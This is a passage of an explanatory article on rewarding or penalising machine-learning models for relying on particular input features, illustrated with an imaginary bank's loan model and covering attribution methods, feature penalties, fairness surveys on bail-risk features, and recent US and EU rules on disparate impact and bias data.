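# Rewarding or penalising a model for relying on particular input features, and the risks of encoding human judgements about which features are appropriate

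## What it means to reward or penalise a model for using a feature

A machine-learning model learns from past cases with known answers to predict the answer in new ones. Each piece of information it receives about a case is a *feature*, such as an applicant's income, a region of pixels in a photograph, or a name in a text. Ordinary training rewards only accurate predictions, so the model may use any feature in any way that helps. Developers, regulators and users often want more than accuracy, such as a model that ignores a person's race or bases its decisions on facts that the person concerned can understand. One way to get this is to build the preference into training, by scoring the model lower for using some features or higher for using others. This requires a person to judge which features are appropriate and a way to measure how much the model uses them.

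Take an imaginary bank whose model scores loan applications from four features: income, postcode, sex, and an engineered score, a number between 0 and 1 that an outside vendor computes from bank transactions by a formula nobody at the bank can explain. Suppose training has produced this rule:

score = 0.05 × (income in thousands − 40) − 0.6 (if the postcode has many past defaults) + 0.4 (if the applicant is a man) + (engineered score − 0.5)

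The bank lends when the score is zero or higher. A woman who earns 44,000, lives in a postcode with many defaults and has an engineered score of 0.7 gets 0.2 − 0.6 + 0 + 0.2 = −0.2, so the bank refuses her. Sex is a *sensitive attribute* here, a personal characteristic that, according to many people or laws, should not drive a decision.

### Reliance and attribution

*Reliance* on a feature is how much the model's output changes when that feature changes and the rest of the input stays fixed. Changing the woman's recorded sex to male raises her score from −0.2 to 0.2, enough for the loan. The model's reliance on sex is therefore 0.4 points, equivalent to 8,000 of extra income. Because this rule is a plain sum, the figure is the same for every applicant. In a neural network, the effect of sex might depend on income or postcode, so a measurement holds only for the applicants tested.

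Holding the other features fixed can also produce implausible applicants. If an applicant with a very low income is moved to the richest postcode, the model has to score a combination that may never have appeared in training, so the result may reveal little about how it treats real people. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by defining an attribution as trustworthy only if its scores predict the effects of interventions and training covered the kind of altered input those interventions create.

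An *attribution* is a number meant to measure how much a feature contributed to one output. Two kinds are common. The *input gradient* is the slope of the output with respect to a feature at the applicant's actual values. In the loan rule, the gradient for income is 0.05 points per thousand. Computing gradients takes little compute, because one backward pass through a neural network gives them for every feature at once. The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, is the average change in the output when a feature is switched from a reference applicant's value to the real applicant's, taken over all possible orders of switching the features one at a time. The Shapley values of all the features add up to the difference between the two applicants' scores.

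Neither number is the same as reliance. If the bank's rule stopped counting income above 60,000, the gradient for income would be zero for an applicant on 90,000, even though a fall to 30,000 could get the application rejected. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, trace this failure to flat stretches of a model's output, where a feature can matter a great deal but have a gradient near zero.

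Shapley values have a different weakness in that they depend on the choice of reference. If the refused woman is compared with an approved woman who earns 50,000, lives in a postcode with few defaults and has an engineered score of 0.6, the gap between them is −0.8 points. Income accounts for −0.3 of this, postcode for −0.6 and the engineered score for +0.1. Sex gets zero because both applicants are women. If the reference is instead an otherwise identical man, sex gets −0.4, even though the model's reliance on sex is 0.4 in both cases.

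US law requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons, and under the official interpretation these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that picks the reasons by their Shapley contributions relative to an approved reference profile. If the imaginary bank used that procedure with a reference of the applicant's own sex, sex could never appear among the reasons.

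An attribution method can also credit a feature that the model never uses. Some versions of the Shapley value handle a missing feature by averaging over people who resemble the applicant in the remaining features. If men in the data earn more, learning that an applicant is a man raises the expected score, so sex receives credit even if the model never uses it. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

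Researchers use the word *faithfulness* for agreement between an attribution and what drives the output, but there is no single test for it. One test is to delete the features that an explanation lists and check whether the output drops. Another is to keep only those features and check whether the output stays about the same. If either of two features is enough for approval, an explanation that lists only one of them fails the first test and passes the second. Shanklin and colleagues prove that common tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared Shapley-based scores for a language model's internal features with the measured effects of changing those features, and most of the associations were not significant after statistical correction. That result is a reason for caution, but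 it covers one model, one layer and one task, so it may not generalise.

### The feature penalty

Nearly every method for steering a model away from a feature during training is a version of one formula:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{j \in D} R_j(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, $L_{\text{task}}$ for its prediction error on the training data, and $D$ for the set of disfavoured features. $R_j$ measures how much the model uses feature $j$. The second term is the *feature penalty*, and $\lambda$, the *penalty strength*, sets its weight relative to prediction error. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the total as small as possible.

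For the bank, let $R$ be the squared weight on sex, which is 0.4² = 0.16. Halving the weight reduces $R$ to 0.04 and the penalty by 0.12λ. Training will make that change if it adds less than 0.12λ to the prediction error. When λ is zero the penalty has no effect, and when λ is very large the result is close to deleting the feature. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) used the squared input gradient as their $R$, on the parts of the input a person had marked as irrelevant. They preferred a soft penalty to deletion because the marks might be imprecise.

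Rewarding a good feature is much the same as penalising its rivals. Suppose that, on a common scale, income and the engineered score are exact copies of each other in the training data. All pairs of weights that add up to 1 then predict equally well. Adding a penalty of λ × (weight on the engineered score)² favours the pair that gives the engineered score 0 and income 1. A reward for using income can be written as a penalty for giving it less than full weight, λ × (1 − weight on income)². Since the weights add up to 1, the shortfall on income equals the weight on the engineered score, so the two terms are identical.

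But the reward needs a target. With a plain bonus of λ for every unit of weight on income, the bonus can grow without limit. Weights of 101 and −100, for example, still add up to 1 and fit the data, but earn a bonus of 101λ. A penalty needs no target because it is smallest when the weight is zero. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant features for a similar reason. They did not know in advance how large the gradients of relevant features should be, and in many models those gradients should be small anyway for cases far from the decision boundary.

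They also showed the shift from one feature to another in an experiment on artificial images of five by five pixels. In one class, the four corners shared a colour and the three top-middle pixels all had different colours. Neither was true in the other class. A model could sort the images perfectly by either rule, and models trained in the ordinary way consistently learned the corner rule. When the researchers penalised gradients in the corners, the model learned the top-middle rule instead. When they penalised both regions strongly, it did no better than guessing.

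With more than two candidate features, the equivalence between penalising one and rewarding another weakens. If the loan model is penalised for using sex, the weight sex loses may go to income or to postcode, whereas a reward for income specifies which feature should gain weight. Postcode may be a *proxy*, a permitted feature that carries information about a disfavoured one. The online textbook chapter *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* gives the classic example of redlining, in which US businesses refused services to whole neighbourhoods by postal code, and the people refused were mostly African Americans. It also notes that several features, each only slightly informative about a sensitive attribute, can together predict it accurately, which makes it hard to list every proxy. Some designs combine penalties and rewards. *A Multi-Component Reward Function with Policy Gradient for Automated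 Feature Selection* (2025) scores a set of features with a penalty for each biased one, a bonus for desired ones, and a further penalty when a chain of links connects a chosen feature to a biased one.

The artificial images also show why feature use matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. A model can reach the same correct answers on the training data by using different features. Ross and colleagues recall a model for prioritising pneumonia patients, which learned that asthma lowers the risk of returning to hospital. Asthma patients in the records did have a lower risk, because hospitals had given them better care from the start. A hospital that acted on the prediction would have withheld the care that lowered their risk.

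### Three reasons for disfavouring a feature

People object to features on different grounds, and each ground brings its own test of whether the penalty worked.

The bank might penalise the model's reliance on sex because using it is unfair, even if sex predicts repayment well and will continue to. Accuracy on new applicants therefore cannot show whether the penalty worked, and may well fall if it did. To find out, the bank has to measure the model's reliance on sex or compare the decisions that men and women receive.

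A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the intended task. Suppose the bank's old applications carried a form number, and one branch with unusually reliable customers used its own series of forms. The model could learn to rely on the series, and would then fail once the bank printed new forms. Accuracy is the right test for this problem, provided the test data break the link between the shortcut and the label. Ross and colleagues added a grey patch to one corner of images of handwritten digits. The patch's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Their network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in the test, compared with 98% and 96% without the patches. They would not have detected the fault if the shade had also depended on the digit in the test images.

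A third objection to the engineered score is that the applicant cannot understand it. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) give the example of a refusal that cites an income below 40,000, which is clear, and a "character" that is too low, which leaves the applicant guessing. They give each feature an *understandability score*, which is users' average rating of how well they understand the feature and its link to the outcome, and they count a low rating against the feature. The method succeeds if users find the explanations clearer and the model stays accurate. Testing this requires asking users, as the same team did in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026).

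A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. If the bank drops the engineered score and relies on postcode, every applicant will understand the reason for a refusal, but the decisions may correlate more closely with race than before. Applying a single λ to one list of "bad" features hides such conflicts unless the bank has recorded why each feature is on the list.

### Limits on inputs and limits on outcomes

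The fairness objection itself splits in two. *Procedural fairness* is fairness of the way a decision is reached, and *outcome fairness* is fairness of how the results fall across groups. A feature penalty acts on the procedure. A common measure of outcomes is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

$$DP = |P(\text{approve} \mid \text{man}) - P(\text{approve} \mid \text{woman})|$$

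Suppose the bank's model uses only income, and the bank lends to everyone who earns more than 40,000. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women earn more than that, the gap in approval rates is 0.20, even though the model does not use sex. The bank could close the gap by setting a lower threshold for women, but sex would then decide some applications, so a change made to satisfy a rule about outcomes can break a rule about inputs.

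Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, measured how much restricting a model's inputs reduces unfair outcomes by itself. They trained small neural networks on nine datasets, using only features weakly correlated with the sensitive attribute. In seven of the nine, the demographic parity gap was below 0.10, their threshold for a fair outcome. In the other two, the gap was smaller than under ordinary training but still above the threshold. It fell from 0.355 to 0.140 between the sexes in a Dutch dataset, and from 0.239 to 0.182 between racial groups in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from proxies that the filter missed. The COMPAS features correlated so strongly with race that the researchers had to loosen their filter from 0.10 to 0.20, and a filter that checks features one at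 a time cannot detect a proxy formed by several features together.

Researchers define procedural fairness in different ways. An earlier definition, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, scores a model by the share of people who consider all its features fair to use. Wang and colleagues object that a model may receive race as an input and still handle similar people from different groups in the same way. They instead compare attributions for matched pairs of people, and found no clear difference between racial groups in an ordinary COMPAS model, even though its outcomes were unequal. However, their measure has the same weaknesses as the attributions it uses, and their statistical test on 100 pairs could have missed a real difference.

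US credit law used to limit both the use of protected characteristics and unequal results, but it recently dropped the limit on results. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, included an "effects test", which the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) dates to 1977. Under this test, a lending practice could be unlawful because of its results for a protected group, whatever the lender intended. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that removed the test, and its page for *12 CFR Part 1002* now states that the Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact. The Act still bans disparate treatment, meaning treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic. A lender with the income-only model would face no claim under the Act for the 0.20 gap alone, but a lender that lowered the threshold for women to close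 the gap could face a claim for using sex. The NCLC announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers had sued the bureau over the rule on October 29, 2026. The NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund represent the plaintiffs.

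## Deciding which features are appropriate, and whose judgement counts

Someone has to list the features that a penalty will discourage. The imaginary bank could survey the public, consult the people its decisions affect, ask experts, or take the list from the law. A survey shows how widely people accept the use of a feature, including features that no law mentions. Refused applicants may know things a general survey misses, such as which records about them are often wrong. Experts know how the data was produced. For example, a doctor could have told the designers of the pneumonia model why its asthma patients did so well. The law is enforceable, but it names only a few attributes.

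Who should judge a feature depends on why it is suspect. Experts and test data are needed to judge a suspected shortcut, because a vote can't settle whether a form number, for example, will keep predicting repayment. Applicants themselves should rate whether they understand a feature. Fairness is harder to judge because people disagree about it and no measurement shows who is right.

Most evidence on how people judge fairness comes from surveys, and it is narrow. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 studies and found almost all the data came from Western democracies. Twenty-three of the studies took place in the US, and criminal justice was the most common subject.

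### What people weigh when they judge a feature

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 people in the US about COMPAS, the commercial tool behind the COMPAS dataset. Of these, 196 were experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The other 380 came from a survey firm and roughly matched the US population in gender, education and politics.

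Respondents read that judges in Broward County, Florida, use a computer program to help decide which defendants to release on bail. They saw ten features from the COMPAS questionnaire, each with a sample question such as "How many of your friends have ever been arrested?" For each feature, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that it was fair to use. They also rated it on eight properties that the researchers took from law, philosophy and social science.

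| Property | Statement that respondents rated | Effect of one more point on the odds of "fair" |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The information is relevant to the decision | × 2.47 |
| Causes outcome | The feature can cause a person to breach bail | × 1.29 |
| Reliability | Someone can assess it reliably | × 1.27 |
| Volitionality | A person can change it by making a choice | × 1.18 |
| Caused by group membership | Belonging to a legally protected group can cause it | × 1.03 (not significant) |
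| Privacy | The information is private | × 0.95 |
| Causes disparity | Using it can harm legally protected groups | × 0.95 (not significant) |
| Causes vicious cycle | Using it can cause a vicious cycle | × 0.84 |

The last column comes from a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no answer. Relevance matters by far the most. If a respondent has an even chance of calling a feature fair, one more point of relevance raises that chance to 71%, while one more point of volitionality raises it only to 54%. The two properties most closely related to discrimination had no significant effect, possibly because none of the ten features was itself a sensitive attribute. The researchers do not expect the same weights to hold for other decisions.

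In a pilot survey, respondents picked their reasons from a list of the eight properties. They chose relevance in 74% of answers and each of the other properties in at least 15%. Fewer than 3% wrote in their own reason, so the list probably covers most of what people consider.

Respondents agreed strongly about only two of the ten features. These are the answers of the Mechanical Turk workers, with ratings of 5 to 7 counted as fair and 1 to 3 as unfair:

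| Feature | Fair | Neutral | Unfair | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% | 3% | 6.38 |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% | 3% | 6.37 |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 7% | 24% | 4.84 |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 9% | 29% | 4.49 |
| Personality | 46% | 10% | 44% | 3.87 |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 9% | 51% | 3.63 |
| Safety of neighbourhood | 30% | 7% | 64% | 3.14 |
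| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 7% | 67% | 2.78 |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 7% | 70% | 2.70 |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 8% | 71% | 2.70 |

The people from the survey firm ranked the features in a similar order but agreed less with one another.

Respondents also disagreed about the properties, especially about causes, such as whether a feature leads people to breach bail or results from belonging to a protected group. Yet one formula, applied to each person's own property ratings, correctly predicted 88% of the Mechanical Turk workers' fairness judgements, compared with 57% for always guessing "fair". Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people reason about fairness in much the same way and differ mainly over which features have which properties. If they are right, anyone writing a list of appropriate features can use data to help settle some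 of these disagreements, such as whether having friends with arrests leads people to reoffend.

A later replication weakens this conclusion. Albach (2021), in *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, put similar questions to 2,157 Mechanical Turk workers about six kinds of decision: bail, child protection, hospital care, insurance, loans and unemployment aid. The eight properties again predicted verdicts well, with 82% accuracy across all six domains. But in most domains, relevance alone predicted verdicts better than any combination of the other seven properties. Perhaps respondents were using "relevant" to mean "fair", in which case the formula would only be predicting their verdicts from the same verdicts in other words.

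To test whether people were treating "relevant" as a synonym for "fair", Albach ran the survey again, replacing relevance with a narrower statement, that using the feature would make the decision more accurate. In most of the six areas, this was still the best single predictor of whether people judged a feature fair. But the full formulas mostly became less accurate, which suggests that some people had treated the two words as synonyms. Many people probably consider a feature fair partly because they believe it helps to get decisions right. A developer can test that belief, which may be wrong.

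Agreement was low here too. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means everyone agreed, only 10 of the 56 features scored above 0.5. Five of the ten were in the loan survey, possibly because features such as income are so directly relevant to repayment.

### Politics, gender and experience

Political views account for some of the disagreement. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2022) asked 329 people in the US to rate eight features for bail decisions. On a five-level scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative", each step towards conservative was associated with an average rating 0.24 points higher, or about one point between the extremes. All political groups still ranked the features in nearly the same order, with current charges and adult record at the top and gender and race at the bottom.

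A bank that drops the two lowest-ranked features would therefore get much the same list from any panel. If it instead dropped every feature rated below the neutral 4, the list would depend more on who sat on the panel. For example, with a respondent's other characteristics at their baseline values, the researchers' model predicts that someone very liberal would rate the number of juvenile misdemeanours 3.4, below the cutoff, and someone very conservative would rate it 5.0.

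Evidence is mixed on whether men and women judge features differently. In *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness*, Pierson (2017) asked 573 people whether a program that recommends courses to students should use gender if this made its recommendations more accurate but steered fewer women towards science. On a seven-point scale, 41% of men and 29% of women answered 4 or above. Women were also less favourable in a social media survey and among computer science students. In the bail survey, respondents' gender made no overall difference. Men rated the use of race a quarter of a point fairer than women did, but the researchers estimated 80 such effects, and chance alone would produce about four at that level of significance. Respondents' gender may matter more when the decision affects men and women differently.

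Ratings of some features differed more by personal experience. People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.82 points lower than others did, and the use of juvenile misdemeanours 0.70 points lower. The survey cannot show whether the hearing changed their minds or whether people who attend hearings differ in other ways. An average largely hides their view, because they made up 15% of the sample and their lower ratings reduced the overall mean for juvenile felonies by only about 0.12 points.

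### Counting the people who accept the whole model

A model uses several features at once, so the bank also needs to know how many people accept the combination. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, define the *process fairness* of a model as the share of people who consider every one of its features fair to use:

$$\text{process fairness}(F) = \frac{\left|\bigcap_{f \in F} U_f\right|}{|U|}$$

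Here $F$ is the set of features in the model, $U$ is everyone who answered the survey, and $U_f$ is the group who consider feature $f$ fair. The intersection, written $\bigcap$, contains only the people who consider every feature in the model fair.

Suppose that 90 of 100 people accept a model's use of income and 80 accept its use of postcode. If the 10 who reject income also reject postcode, 80 people accept both features. If nobody rejects both, 30 people reject one feature and 70 accept both. The model's process fairness is therefore between 0.70 and 0.80, and finding the exact value requires each person's answers about both features. Averaging the two acceptance rates gives 85%, which is higher than the largest possible share of people who accept both.

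Majority votes on individual features can even hide unanimous opposition to a model. Suppose a model uses three features and each of 100 people objects to exactly one, with 34 against the first, 33 against the second and 33 against the third. Every feature wins its vote by about two to one, yet nobody accepts the model. Average ratings can also hide disagreement. In the bail survey, personality had a mean rating of 3.87, close to neutral, but only 10% of respondents were neutral and the rest were split almost evenly.

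What people accept may also depend on what a feature does to the results. The researchers therefore asked three questions about each feature: whether it is fair to use, whether it is fair if it makes predictions more accurate, and whether it is fair if it makes one group more likely than another to receive a false high-risk prediction. Write $U_f^A$ for the people who accept the feature if it raises accuracy, and $U_f^D$ for those who accept it even if it raises disparity. The two conditional versions of process fairness replace $U_f$ in the formula with

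$$A_f = \begin{cases} U_f^A & \text{if } f \text{ raises accuracy} \\ U_f & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\text{or}\qquad D_f = \begin{cases} U_f^D & \text{if } f \text{ raises disparity} \\ U_f & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

People supply the moral judgement, and the data show which condition holds, though the answer can depend on the comparison. In this version, the researchers add each feature to an empty model and check whether accuracy rises by more than a small threshold. A 2016 forerunner, *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* by Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, instead removed each feature from the finished model. If income and the bank's engineered score carried the same information, each would raise accuracy on its own, but removing either from a model with both would not change accuracy. The two methods could then give different scores from the same survey answers.

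The 2016 survey asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers about nine features in the COMPAS dataset. 95% accepted the use of the number of prior offences outright, and 83% accepted it even if it made Black people more likely than white people to receive a high-risk assessment. Only 21% accepted the use of race, though this rose to 42% if race made the estimate more accurate and fell to 17% if it increased the racial disparity.

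The researchers then trained a model on each of the 512 possible combinations of the nine features. A model with no features was right 55.6% of the time. The most accurate model reached 68.1%, but only 12% of respondents accepted all its features. A model that used only the number of prior offences reached 63.0%, and 95% accepted it. It achieved about 60% of the possible gain in accuracy over the model with no features, but made roughly 50 more errors per 1,000 defendants than the most accurate model.

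Process fairness has two limitations as a guide to training. Adding a feature can never raise the unconditional score, so a model that uses no features always gets the best score, and the bank still has to decide how much accuracy to give up. The score also doesn't measure how strongly the model relies on each feature. A feature penalty that halves the weight on age would leave process fairness unchanged, although some people who reject age as a major factor might accept it as a minor one.

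### From a majority's objection to a ban

In the bail survey, 64% of the Mechanical Turk workers considered it unfair to use the safety of a defendant's neighbourhood. Concluding from this that the model should not use the feature requires four assumptions, any of which could be wrong: that respondents understood what the feature does, that a majority may decide for everyone, that the majority's view will last, and that the unfairness outweighs whatever the feature contributes.

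Grgić-Hlača and colleagues think that people understand whether a feature is voluntary, private, reliable or relevant, but are bad at predicting how it affects decisions. The researchers' conditional questions help only in part, because respondents learn that accuracy or disparity would rise but not by how much. A respondent might accept the use of age to prevent 100 errors per 1,000 defendants but not to prevent one. The questions also leave out what happens after a feature is removed. If the model then relies on a close proxy for neighbourhood, the people who objected to using neighbourhood have gained little. And if Albach is right that people value features they expect to improve accuracy, removing many of them could make the whole model seem less fair.

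Relying on the majority view may also overlook the people who bear the consequences. The 15% of respondents who had attended a bail hearing barely affected the average. When Albach removed white respondents from the hospital survey that used the accuracy statement, the belief that a feature causes the outcome predicted verdicts better than the belief that it improves accuracy. The subgroup was small, but a conclusion about "people" can evidently depend on who is in the majority.

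Asking people whether a feature is fair to use may also be too vague to support a ban. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people. Some read about an algorithm that treated all groups equally, some about one that favoured historically privileged groups, and others about one that favoured historically marginalised groups. Respondents of all political leanings and identities liked equal treatment and condemned favouring the privileged, but they disagreed about favouring the marginalised. For hiring, liberals rated it as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated it as badly as favouring the privileged. For bail, racial minorities and the dominant racial group disagreed in a similar way. Someone who answers no to "is it fair to use race?" may therefore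 object to one use of race but not another.

Information can change people's views, but it does not always bring them closer to agreement. Pierson surveyed 87 computer science students before and after an hour's lecture and discussion on algorithmic fairness, and 92% reported that at least one of their opinions had changed, mostly slightly. They became more willing to let the course program use gender, but their answers also became more spread out. One likely reason for the greater willingness is that the lecture explained how other features can reveal gender even when a program does not receive it. Pierson gave the lecture and had no comparison group, so a different lecture might have moved the students the other way. In Lima and colleagues' experiments, telling people about historical injustice did not change their view of algorithms that favour marginalised groups.

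Defenders of the majority can reply that these objections put too much weight on consequences. Someone who thinks it wrong to hold a man in jail because his father was once arrested may not be predicting anything about error rates. They may simply think the son isn't responsible for his father's arrest, and that reason applies however well the feature predicts. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues link process fairness to deontological ethics, which judges some acts as right or wrong whatever their results.

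The 2016 survey roughly measures how common such objections are. For race, 79% of respondents objected at first, and 58% still objected if using race made the estimate more accurate. For gender, the figures were 74% and 45%. Most objectors didn't change their answer, so many people do hold the view the reply describes. A sizeable minority did change theirs, so their first objection rested at least partly on a belief about accuracy. The bank should give this minority evidence that the feature improves accuracy, and should explain to the other objectors why accuracy should override their objection.

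Fair procedure does not always require removing a feature that people object to. Starke and colleagues point out that computer scientists often reduce procedural fairness to the choice of inputs, while social scientists also consider whether decisions are consistent and whether a person can get one reversed. If the bank keeps the feature, a working appeals process might answer part of the objection.

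### What the law fixes

US law forbids lenders from treating applicants differently by race or sex, even if every customer approves. But the public objects to many more features than the law bans. A majority of the Mechanical Turk workers in the bail survey called five of its ten features unfair, although anti-discrimination law bans none of the ten as inputs, because none directly records a protected characteristic.

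Laws differ more over unequal effects. Researchers often test for these effects with the 80% rule. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) defines the rule as requiring that the disadvantaged group receive favourable decisions at a rate at least 0.8 times the other group's. The income-only model from the previous section fails this test because it approves 40% of women and 60% of men, a ratio of 0.67.

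In the US, the legal importance of such a result has shrunk. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact. A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the effects test from its credit rules, a change now being challenged in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote liability for unequal effects in employment into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. A ratio of 0.67 could therefore still support a claim against an employer even when it no longer supports one against a lender under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

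Even if the bank is banned from using ethnicity in its model, it needs to know people's ethnicity to find out whether the model treats ethnic groups differently or whether postcode works as a proxy. But European data protection law restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health and political opinions. The EU's AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias, and the EU rewrote that exception in 2026.

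The European Commission's original proposal, available on the Austrian Parliament's website, would have let providers and deployers of all AI systems process such data for this purpose, with safeguards. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities responded in January 2026 that this processing should still be allowed only where strictly necessary and within a clearly limited scope. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the Official Journal on July 24. It took effect three days later.

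Under the new Article 4a, providers of high-risk systems may still process special categories of data only as far as strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The permission is for finding and correcting bias, so it does not allow a lender to score applicants by ethnicity. A lender that wanted to penalise its model during training for relying on ethnic proxies would need ethnic data, and would have to show that no substitute would work. The same law postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

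### A written record for each feature

Surveys, experts and laws can all change, and a bare list of forbidden features does not show which entries need another look. The bank can avoid this by keeping a short record for every feature it decides to penalise, reward or keep despite objections. Here is what one might contain for postcode, with imaginary figures:

| Entry | Record for postcode |
|---|---|
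| Reason | Fairness. It acts as a proxy for race, and applicants cannot easily change it. It is not a shortcut, since past defaults in an area do predict repayment. |
| Who judged | 61% of 400 surveyed customers objected, as did 17 of 20 refused applicants from the areas concerned. The credit-risk team wanted to keep it. The lending director decided. |
| Scope | Decisions on personal loans. The bank may still use the address to check identity. |
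| Strength | Reduce, do not delete. The largest allowed effect is 0.1 points, down from 0.6. |
| Expected effect | More approvals in areas with many defaults, and at most 5 more wrong decisions per 1,000. The weight may move to the engineered score. |
| Date of review | In 12 months, or sooner if the law, the data or the loan product changes. |
| Route for objection | A refused applicant can ask a loan officer to reconsider the case without postcode and must get a written answer within 30 days. |

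The reason determines which test the bank should run later. Listing the judges separately shows the views of the 17 refused applicants, which a pooled vote would have hidden among those of 400 customers. The scope should state how the bank uses the feature as well as where, because Lima and colleagues' respondents distinguished sharply between uses of the same attribute. It should also name the country and the type of decision, since the rules for lending and hiring now differ even within the US.

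The bank should write down the strength and expected effect before training, so that it can compare them with what happens. The original rule gave the woman a score of −0.2 and refused her the loan. Cutting the postcode deduction from 0.6 to 0.1 would raise her score to 0.3 and get her the loan if every other weight stayed the same. Retraining will usually change the other weights too, so the bank should record that result as a prediction to check.

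## Removing a feature or giving it a price in a simple model

In its record for postcode, the bank caps the feature's effect at 0.1 points, down from 0.6. The bank's model adds up weighted features, and there are four main ways to weaken a feature in such a model. They differ mostly in how they affect the remaining features.

### Four ways to weaken a feature

Deleting the feature is the bluntest method. If the bank drops the postcode column and retrains, the model's direct reliance on postcode is exactly zero, but the model can still use income as a partial proxy for postcode.

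The bank could instead let a selection procedure decide whether postcode is worth having. Belitz, Jiang and Bosch (2021), in *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, judge each new feature by its effect on

$$\text{accuracy} - w \times \text{unfairness}$$

where $w$ is the unfairness weight. Their accuracy measure is AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose postcode would raise AUC by 0.02 and unfairness by 0.03. With $w = 0$ the procedure adds it, with $w = 1$ it leaves it out, and the break-even weight is 0.67.

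Belitz and colleagues tried five weights from 0 to 4 on three public datasets and a simulated one, with three kinds of classifier and six definitions of unfairness. In most combinations, unfairness fell as the weight rose, and the procedure chose sensitive features less often. Accuracy also fell, roughly in proportion. Where unfairness was low to begin with, neither changed. The formula penalises a statistical measure of unfairness, not people's objections to a feature, despite the word "procedurally" in the paper's title. The procedure can therefore keep a feature that most people reject, as long as the feature doesn't make that measure worse.

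A penalty allows something between in and out. Matloff and Zhang (2022), in *A Novel Regularization Approach to Fair ML*, call their version *explicitly deweighted features*. It chooses the weights $w_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \sum_j d_j^2 w_j^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the true answer for person $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction. The developer sets $d_j$ to zero for features that should not be penalised and higher for more suspect ones. This method gives each feature its own penalty, whereas ridge regression, a standard technique, shrinks all the weights with one common penalty. The solution is still a single formula, $w = (X^\top X + D^2)^{-1} X^\top y$, where $X$ is the table of features and $D^2$ has the penalties on its diagonal.

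Ordinary regression software can fit this model if the developer adds an artificial person to the data for each penalised feature. This person has a value of $d_j$ on that feature, zero on everything else, and a true answer of zero. The model's prediction for this person is $d_j w_j$, so the squared error equals the penalty on that feature.

The last option is to train with the disfavoured feature and then neutralise it by giving every applicant the same value for it, such as the average. A case with two features shows why one would include a feature only to neutralise it later.

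### Where the weight goes

Let $x$ be a permitted feature and $z$ a disfavoured one, both standardised to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with correlation $\rho$. The true answer is $y = \beta_x x + \beta_z z$ plus noise that neither feature predicts. The developer fits $\hat{y} = w_x x + w_z z$ by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}E\left[(y - \hat{y})^2\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w_z^2$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to $w_x$ and $w_z$ to zero gives

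$$(\beta_x - w_x) + \rho(\beta_z - w_z) = 0$$
$$(\beta_z - w_z) + \rho(\beta_x - w_x) = \lambda w_z$$

The first equation says how much weight $x$ picks up when $z$ loses some. Substituting it into the second gives $(1-\rho^2)(\beta_z - w_z) = \lambda w_z$, and so

$$w_z = \frac{\beta_z(1-\rho^2)}{1-\rho^2+\lambda}, \qquad w_x = \beta_x + \rho(\beta_z - w_z)$$
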